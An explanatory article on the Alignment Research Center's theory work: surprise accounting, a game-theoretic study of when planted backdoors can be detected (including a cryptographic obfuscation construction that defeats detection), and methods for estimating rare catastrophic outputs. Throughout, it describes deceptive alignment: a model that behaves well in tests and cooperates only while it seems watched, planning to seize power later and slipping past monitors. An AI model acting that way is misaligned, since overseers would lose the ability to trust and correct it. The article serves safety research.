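# ARC's theory research after 2023: surprise accounting, backdoor detection and the estimation of rare failures

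## Heuristic explanations, formal proofs and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what a neural network will do in untested situations. Paul Christiano founded it after leading OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, the evaluation organization METR began at ARC as ARC Evals. The theory group kept ARC's name when the two separated. Christiano left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also appointed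 Christiano to its board.

ARC's early work concerned "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report information it has even where people cannot check the answer. The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If the cameras show a diamond, the diamond may be safe, or the AI may have tampered with the cameras to produce the same picture. ARC has since dropped most of the approaches it first considered. The one it kept is based on the idea that the network arrives at the picture differently in the two cases, so a good enough account of the computation would tell them apart. Since late 2022 ARC has tried to work out what such an account could be. It would be a mathematical object that other programs use, and people would not need to read it.

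The same account would help with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later. Testing on samples is a weak safeguard against this, because a model that can tell a test from real use could pass every test and still fail afterwards. A tester who draws a million inputs and sees no failure can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. ARC (2026) therefore follows a strict rule that a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to assume that the average error is low.

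A proof would remove the dependence on samples. In formal verification, people state a property of a program as a theorem and a computer checks each step of the proof, so the property holds for every input the theorem covers, including untested ones. For a network, the theorem might be that its average score over some class of inputs is at least b. A hidden tendency to misbehave on some of those inputs would lower the true average, and no valid proof could establish a value of b above that average.

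### Proofs about a small transformer

With ARC's funding, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove such theorems about a network small enough that a computer can also check every input. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Their network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head weighs some positions of the input more than others. The network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which got 99.92 percent of inputs right on average.

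The algorithm is simple. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output. Other contributions, such as a number's position in the list, are small enough to ignore in practice, but a proof has to account for them.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. Each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, which makes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The cubic proof uses some knowledge of the network's mechanism. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on every related sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proof therefore checks only these simpler sequences, and their count grows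 with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64) instead of the fourth power. The sub-cubic proofs are even shorter because they group together all the numbers far enough below the maximum and assume the worst about them, so they never loop over three numbers at once.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
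| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior given everything the proof assumes about its structure. Shorter proofs tend to have fewer of them. The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and loses fewer than five points of accuracy. The next step reduces the arithmetic by only another factor of sixteen and loses another 25 points.

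The last two rows are the best evidence in the study that understanding matters. Suppose a proof needs the worst case of a sum of two terms that share a variable. If it bounds the terms separately, the shared variable can take a different value in each term, which never happens in the network. The mean+diff trick moves the average part of one term into the other, so that the proof bounds only a small remainder separately. It works when somebody already knows that the remainder is small, and here that knowledge doubled the guarantee with the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found tighter bounds for the copies of the network that better fitted their simplified description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, adopts the method for this reason, to grade an explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

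Still, the guarantees become much weaker as the proofs get shorter, and one matrix in the attention head shows why. It is a product of four smaller matrices, each of which has a large, well-understood part and a remainder that looks like noise. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) report that the largest difference within a row of the resulting error term is about 1.8 when everything is multiplied out. Bounding the factors one at a time, and assuming at each step that the errors line up in the worst possible way, gives about 97. With an error term that large, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about accuracy.

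ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs will not scale because they have to account for every way in which the parts of a network interact, even when the interaction is incidental to the behavior in question. Each incidental interaction leaves an error term that needs a worst-case bound, and the bounds multiply through the layers. Gross and colleagues similarly suspect that there may often be no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers, even though in practice it doesn't. One toy network with one layer cannot settle the matter, and the tricks that rescued some of the sub-cubic proofs suggest that there are others to be found. But the errors grew fiftyfold within a single matrix product, and a large language model chains together many such products. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible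 at a much larger scale* reported in October 2026 that AI-written proofs now cover ordinary software libraries, but this does not answer ARC's point about networks, because no programmer laid out their weights in separable parts.

### Best guesses in place of bounds

ARC sees a general difficulty behind the technical one, which is that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Its examples in 2024 included the normality of π (roughly, that every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence) and the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. It remains open despite this year's run of AI proofs, and on 1 December 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it on a social network for mathematicians as a candidate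 for the hardest open problem that is easy to explain. Yet both conjectures have informal arguments that persuade most people who hear them. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth of them should be zeros.

ARC wants to make heuristic explanations a respectable kind of argument. A heuristic explanation is a best guess about a computation that assumes only the structure that someone has pointed out, and it changes when someone points out more. Its basic step is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to relate them. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this principle, the presumption of independence, in a 2022 paper.

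Prime numbers show how this works. A number near n is prime with a chance of about 1/ln n. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime with a chance of about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these chances grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many such pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture. The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many prime pairs n and n + 1, since one of any two neighbors is even. Taking even numbers into account changes both estimates. The one for neighbors drops to zero (apart from 2 and 3), and the one for twins doubles, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Divisibility by 3 and by larger primes adjusts the figure further. Each estimate uses all the structure found so far, but none is a proof.

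Later discoveries can overturn a heuristic explanation but not a proof. This is a weakness in a safety argument, because the structure nobody has noticed could be the dangerous part. ARC hopes to compensate by searching thoroughly for structure, and notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find a neuron that detects curves by reading from an earlier curve-detecting neuron, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless they find one.

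In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied the idea to a network of the same design that reads ten different numbers instead of four. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to check by brute force. The goal was to estimate the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

Wu's procedure considers each possible maximum separately. If the maximum is 50, for example, the other numbers are spread evenly below it, so Wu can compute the distribution of raw attention scores almost exactly. The network turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. Wu assumes that the terms in this sum are independent, and makes the same assumption when adding up the contributions to each possible output. The procedure stores each distribution as ten values, the average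 of each tenth. Finally, it averages the results over all 64 possible maxima, weighted by how likely each is.

The estimate was 0.99992, and sampling gave 0.99990. This result can't be compared directly with the cubic proof's 95.31 percent, because the two figures measure different things on different networks. The network was also so close to perfect that a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to the weights of copies of the network. The estimate still followed the true value, but was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The presumption of independence therefore preserves accuracy that worst-case bounds lose, but it doesn't make the calculation much faster, since the running time still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

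### Surprise accounting

If explanations are to replace proofs, we need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Proofs can be judged by their length and the tightness of the bound. ARC proposes to score a heuristic explanation in bits, the unit of surprise in information theory. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The score has two parts.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

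Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which measures how many things in it just happened to work out, or equivalently how many free choices it contains. The second is the surprise that remains, which measures how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who has accepted the explanation.

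ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two trees, each made of seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

With no explanation at all, each of the 2⁸ = 256 inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE with equal chance, which makes one bit of surprise per input:

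0 + 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 bits

Now suppose somebody notices that the last gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so the observation costs one bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three times out of four, and the output becomes much less surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. For the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair carries a NOT; for the seven pairs further along, both wires do or neither does. Recording this costs 15 bits, one per pair. It makes partner wires at the inputs exact opposites, a correlation of −1. At the next layer, the correlation survives if one partner gate is an AND and the other an OR, and disappears if they are the same. With the gate types still unexplained, each case is equally likely, so the correlation halves on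 average. After three layers it is −0.125. The last gate outputs FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE, and the chance of that falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The chance of TRUE is then 0.78125:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits

Fifteen bits of explanation have saved 15.08 bits of surprise, so by this measure the pattern was barely worth mentioning. It pays off with one more observation. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. That costs seven bits for the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half, and a statement joined by OR to its own negation is always true:

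23 + 256 × log₂(1/1) = 23 bits

The circuit has no deeper pattern to find, because whoever built it picked the top half at random and then copied it in negated form. ARC draws from this the rule that the search can stop when the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior, since there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. Under the same rule, a lookup table counts as a good explanation of facts a network has memorized, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

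This example relied on checking all 256 inputs, which is impossible for the networks that matter. ARC proposes explaining what sampling can establish, then using the explanation to infer how the network behaves on the remaining inputs. The 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best one for the weaker observation that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 percent of the time, and anyone who found it that way would learn that the circuit outputs TRUE for the remaining one percent as well.

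A more stubborn difficulty is deciding how many bits of surprise to assign to each observation. Noticing the OR counts as one bit only because ARC assumes a reference class, a population of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely types of gate, the same observation would count as two bits. Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is arbitrary and an obstacle to a formal theory. ARC would also like to permit explanations that mix several reference classes, or that use one matching no exact probability distribution, which makes counting the bits harder still. In October 2024 ARC called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". Even the toy network lacks a complete accounting. By ARC's reasoning, the limit on total surprise for an explanation of the network should be roughly its number of parameters,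 about 8,500. Wu had not done the calculation but strongly suspected that the estimator exceeds this limit.

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which also adds the length of a model to the length of the data given the model. But minimum description length holds only the 256 pairs of inputs and outputs fixed, so it would replace the circuit with a trivial one that always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and is used to explain why it behaves as it does. That explanation is what matters for safety, because a simpler model that agrees with the network on the test data doesn't help predict where the two will differ.

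### Explanations of limited size

For a real network, ARC would search for an explanation automatically, because it does not expect people to notice the patterns. It would write down a generic explanation with many free parameters and adjust them to minimize total surprise, using gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. The search would run alongside training, at a cost developers could afford.

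David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks this is where the plan is most likely to fail. ARC recommends his critique to its readers. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation has to take such facts as given. Other facts have deeper reasons that the model never learned. It may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without learning any theory of gravity, and a search for that theory could use up all its resources on physics. So the search must leave some things unexplained. Matolcsi worries that "the model behaves well when asked to" could be one of them. If the model behaves well in tests as part of a plan to gain power later, an explanation that takes the good behavior as given would miss the plan, which is what matters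 most. Scheming also need not improve the model's performance, so a search that rewards explaining performance may not investigate it.

While Matolcsi was there, ARC's answer was that a well-chosen scoring rule would direct the effort to the right places, much as ordinary training already determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives, but nobody had such a rule. By 2026 ARC no longer wanted to choose where the effort should go. It now hopes for a single explanation that covers all the structure training has put in the network and is about as large as the network itself, so a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with about a trillion parameters. The estimating program would handle unstructured detail. It becomes more accurate with more computing time and, according to ARC's matching sampling principle, should do at least as well as sampling. Only facts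 about the outside world would be taken as given, preferably simple ones. A search that favors simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", should not select "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

The new answer addresses the objection about limited capacity better than the old one did, because it no longer depends on guessing in advance where deception might occur. It is also much more demanding, since ARC now has to explain everything a network computes, using compute in proportion to that used for training. If ARC cannot do this for networks trained on purely mathematical tasks, it can no longer attribute the failure to brute facts about the world. As of June 2026, ARC had no non-trivial case in which it fully understood how to find the structure in a computation and use it in an estimate.

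## When a hidden backdoor can be detected

Deceptive alignment resembles a backdoor, which computer scientists can study mathematically. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on one particular input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Random tests will almost certainly miss the trigger, just as they would miss the rare situation in which a deceptive model stops cooperating. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out when a defender who can read the whole function can still detect the trigger.

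Detecting a backdoor by examining a model without a particular input to check can be infeasible. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three coauthors showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain models that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), deciding whether a standard kind of network has a trigger is, in the worst case, one of the problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender a particular input and ask only whether it is the trigger. That may be enough for safety, because a monitor could check each input while the model is in use.

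### The game

Each function takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Both functions in the game must come from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on the trigger, and the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
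4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender reads the function, runs it on further random inputs if that helps, and accepts or rejects. Accepting f wins, and so does rejecting f*. The defender also wins on receiving an f* that breaks the rules in step 3.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. Guessing wins half the time, so the definition is only meaningful when 1 − δ is above one half.

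The order of the first three moves matters. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that almost always agree and use an input on which the functions differ. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. Even a random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest, and all inputs are equally likely. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender gets a function with one random special input, and an unrelated random input. The two cases look the same because the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of adding one.

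Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to f first. The trigger then almost certainly falls where f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 almost never loses.

### Defense with unlimited computation

How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class in the last example has VC dimension 1 because it can give any one input either label but can't label two inputs 1 at the same time. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly similar to its number of parameters.

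Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible defender's chance of losing lies between two bounds, until it reaches the one half that guessing would give:

½(d − 1)ε ≤ chance of losing ≤ 15dε

The defender can therefore win reliably when ε is small compared with 1/d, and only then.

The winning method tries to predict what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. The defender labels random inputs using the function it was given, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the suspicious input's label from these examples alone. It repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling". A set of examples can mislead the learner if it includes an input where the backdoored function differs from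 the original. Small sets usually avoid such inputs, but the learner needs enough examples to predict well.

If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, sets of about 200,000 examples meet both requirements. At most one set in five contains a misleading example, and the learner's own error rate is at most 0.5 percent. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

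The other bound comes from an attacker who picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and labels them at random. To insert the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of one of these inputs, the trigger. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can't tell whether a backdoor was inserted.

### Defense in reasonable time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if such a method works whenever ε is below some threshold, which may shrink polynomially.

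The voting method runs in polynomial time if the function class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable and the learning algorithm makes the predictions. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labeled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that agrees with the function on nearly all inputs. The algorithm must work for every input distribution and any chosen error rate and failure probability, though smaller values may take polynomially longer.

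The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. One counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. The defender therefore wins by always accepting, even though no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class.

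The defender wins this case only because the attacker has no legal move. A variation fixes this by letting each function override its output on any one input. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the override is visible in the function's description, so the defender only has to check whether it applies to the given input. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the separation also holds without the random oracle. They have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, but they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

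### Decision trees

Decision trees are a natural class for which defense is much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Here all inputs are equally likely, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads to reach it.

Suppose both trees in the game have at most 1,000 leaves. The defender runs the given tree once on the given input and rejects if the leaf it reaches is deeper than 16. An ordinary input is random, so it reaches any particular leaf at depth 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁷, and any deeper leaf with a lower probability. The tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.76 percent, of ordinary inputs.

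If the trigger reaches a leaf no deeper than 16 in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees together read at most 32 of its bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. At least 2⁻³² of all inputs match, or about one in 4.3 billion. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs must therefore put the trigger in a deep leaf of at least one tree. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the trigger, so the trigger lands in one of that tree's deep leaves less than 1 percent of the time. Otherwise the deep leaf is in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects. The test therefore catches more than 99 percent of random triggers, but not all of them.

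For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s. The proof requires that ε < δ²/s² and that the input bits are independent.

This method examines how the tree arrived at its answer, without running it on any other input, which is why Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defense. They would like to find more such defenses, but an example by Thomas Read shows that simple versions can fail. Read's original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which changes the answer on exactly one input. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that checks whether every bit except the last is 1. With 21 bits, this is true of about one random input in a million, so a defender would notice when it happened. But Read found an equivalent way to write the formula in which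 every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. No single gate then does anything unusual on the trigger, so a defender would probably have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

### Obfuscation

For general programs, efficient defense is impossible if certain cryptographic tools exist. The main one is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a circuit without changing what it computes. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) defines it as secure if, for any two circuits of the same size that agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

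The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. With a suitable function, the key's owner can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still gives the right output for every other input but reveals nothing about the output for that one.

Christiano and colleagues let f be an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key. For f*, the attacker punctures the key at the trigger, writes the wrong output for the trigger into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The argument compares both with a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the correct output written in. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the output bit for the trigger, and a defender who has only the punctured key can't tell whether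 that bit is right. The defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing at telling f from f*, even when given the trigger.

A defender with unlimited time would win this game easily, because the backdoor affects only one input in 2ⁿ, while the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits grows only polynomially with n. The attacker's only advantage is that finding the backdoor takes too much computation.

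The theorem rests on two unproven assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The pseudorandom function is built from these. Proving that they exist would also prove that P and NP are different, which is an open problem. The second assumption is that an efficient obfuscator exists. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions. It is far from practical, but the theorem only requires it to run in polynomial time. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts the running time of such schemes above the tenth power of a security parameter that is usually 100 or more, which means at least 10²⁰ steps.

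The AI discoveries in cryptography in late 2026 come close to these assumptions but refute neither. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, the regular grids of points behind much recent cryptography. The theorem's defender uses an ordinary computer, however, and Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream lattice systems for ordinary computers. CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far more than polynomial time.

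On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the schemes. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular obfuscator depends on an affected scheme. But the theorem requires only that some secure obfuscator exists, so breaking one design would not refute it.

### Backdoors in practice

The attacker in this theorem writes the function directly. Many real attackers have less power because they can only slip bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of such examples, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can recover the rule by repeating the attacker's training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender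 to learn. However, the defender must already have examples of triggers.

Without them, the triggers of even crude backdoors are hard to find. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and could easily tell that something was odd about them. But their best method recovered the trigger only 42 percent of the time and two others never did, even though the defender knew what behavior the attacker wanted.

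Some defenders skip detection and try to remove the backdoor's effect. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, gives the example of a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. To add 595 and 1431 safely, a user can pick a random number r, have the calculator add 595 + r and 1431 − r, and take the most common answer over many choices of r. This works because addition has a known structure. Similar tricks exist for functions such as polynomials, but not for language models in general.

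### What carries over to deceptive alignment

ARC studied the game because it can serve as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, and f* is one that cooperates only while it seems to be in training. The trigger is an input with signs that training is over, and the training process corresponds to the attacker.

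The result for unlimited computation seems encouraging at first, because the defender wins when ε is small, and ε is probably small. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the two models disagreed on more than about 1/d of inputs, the disagreements would show up during training and the bad behavior would be trained away.

A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is being watched, so it isn't random. Distillation plus ensembling works because small random samples tend to miss a random trigger, and it may not help against a trigger the model arrived at by reasoning. Retraining from scratch could also produce a deceptive model for the same reasons as the first time. ARC concludes that distillation plus ensembling exploits this flaw in the analogy between backdoored and deceptive models. A mechanistic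 defense might carry over better, since it could look for the part of the computation that detects when the model is not in training, but the decision-tree test is far from doing this.

The obfuscation theorem is also an imperfect fit, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC still takes it seriously because trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers can't read most of what they compute. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient method that sees only the finished weights can expose every backdoor, however good its heuristic explanations are. ARC would have to show that backdoors are easier to detect in trained networks than in the worst case, or give the defender more information.

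ARC chose to give the defender more information. In the theorem's construction, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct output for any input and compare it with the circuit's output. The attacker used this key to build the function, and the equivalent information for a neural network comes from its training process. ARC now plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, so that the program that estimates the model's behavior can use whatever the model learns. If the model's plan relied on a scientific fact unknown to people, the estimate would take that fact into account too. ARC has also worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, a broader and less formal version of the detection problem that aims to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly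 on hold.

ARC thinks an observer of the training process can probably extract everything the model learns, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The key in the theorem is a single short string that explains the whole function, whereas training produces a long series of small changes to the weights, and someone still has to work out what structure each change adds. The plan also depends on the developer's cooperation, because an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights is no better off than the defender in the theorem.

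## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In the backdoor game, the defender judges a particular input, but developers about to release a model have only a rough idea of what users will ask. ARC therefore also studies low probability estimation, the problem of estimating how often a model produces a given output when that output is too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything like a doomsday device.

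The model M turns an input x, here a project description, into an output M(x). A distribution D sets how likely each input is. The catastrophe detector C is a program that reads the output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The goal is to estimate this probability for a random x from D:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

Naive sampling runs the model on n random inputs and reports the fraction of outputs that the detector flags. This works when the probability of a flagged output is well above 1/n. But if that probability is one in ten million and the tester can run only 65,536 samples, the chance of seeing even one flagged output is about 0.65 percent, so the estimate is almost always zero. Otherwise, it is at least 1/65,536, which is more than 150 times too high. A tester who gets zero also can't tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

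Such rare failures matter because a deployed model may receive far more inputs than testers can try, and some users will search for inputs that cause failures. They also matter for deceptive alignment. A deceptive model that is very good at recognizing tests should still occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it did so once in a trillion inputs, testing would never reveal it, but a catastrophe would still be far more likely than with an honest model, which would be very unlikely to produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. Even a quite inaccurate estimate of this probability could therefore distinguish the two models.

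ARC doesn't yet know how to build a good catastrophe detector. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI that has more time than the model it checks. This AI can query the model and run experiments, and it flags whatever it doesn't understand. In the online discussion of *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. The plan fails if the model can identify catastrophes that the detector never catches, or if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. ARC has set this problem aside because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail.

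A good estimate could also help make a model safer. In adversarial training, a "red team" searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on them. Developers could instead use gradient descent to lower the estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from failing inputs, this is essentially adversarial training. But an estimate can also come from the model's internal structure. Suppose the detector only reacts to outputs that are extreme in 20 directions at once, and each direction depends on a separate feature of the model that is active on one percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the detector reacts with probability (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No red team would find such an input by chance, but gradient descent could still lower the estimate.

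### Four estimation methods

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on a simple version of the problem. They used the output of one particular token, a word or piece of a word, as a stand-in for a catastrophe. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and always outputs the highest-scoring token. The randomness therefore comes entirely from the input, whose tokens are drawn independently.

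Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target token more common than it is under the original distribution p, then correct for the change:

Pr[M(x) = target] = average over x from q of p(x)/q(x) if M(x) = target, and 0 otherwise

For example, if an input that produces the rare output is 1,000 times more likely under q than under p, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can generate every input that produces the rare output, but a poor choice of q makes it very noisy.

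Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each input position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. These effects depend on the rest of the input, so the method recalculates them after every batch of 256 samples. It averages the estimates from all 256 batches.

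ITGIS adjusts each position separately, so it can't account for combinations of tokens. For example, it can't capture that the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead uses a distribution q that favors whole inputs on which the target's logit is high. It can't sample from q directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit each input in proportion to its probability under q. MHIS discards the first third of the walk because the walk takes time to settle down.

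The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each input. It treats this gap as normally distributed and calculates the probability that it is zero or less.

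Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the one that applies ARC's presumption of independence. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 2¹⁶ = 65,536 random inputs and save the vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits each time.
2. Rescale these vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target, and call its direction d.
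4. Split each saved vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives 2³² (about 4.3 billion) synthetic vectors, and report the fraction that produce the target.

In the last step, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval for any given b. The program can therefore sort the a values once and count how many fall inside each b's interval, instead of checking billions of pairs.

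The recombination helps when the target needs both parts to be unusually favorable. The sample may contain one input with a favorable a and another with a favorable b, but none with both. In an idealized case where the two parts are independent, normally distributed and equally important, QLD needs about 1/√p samples for an event of probability p, while naive sampling needs about 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. The synthetic vectors don't help if only one part matters.

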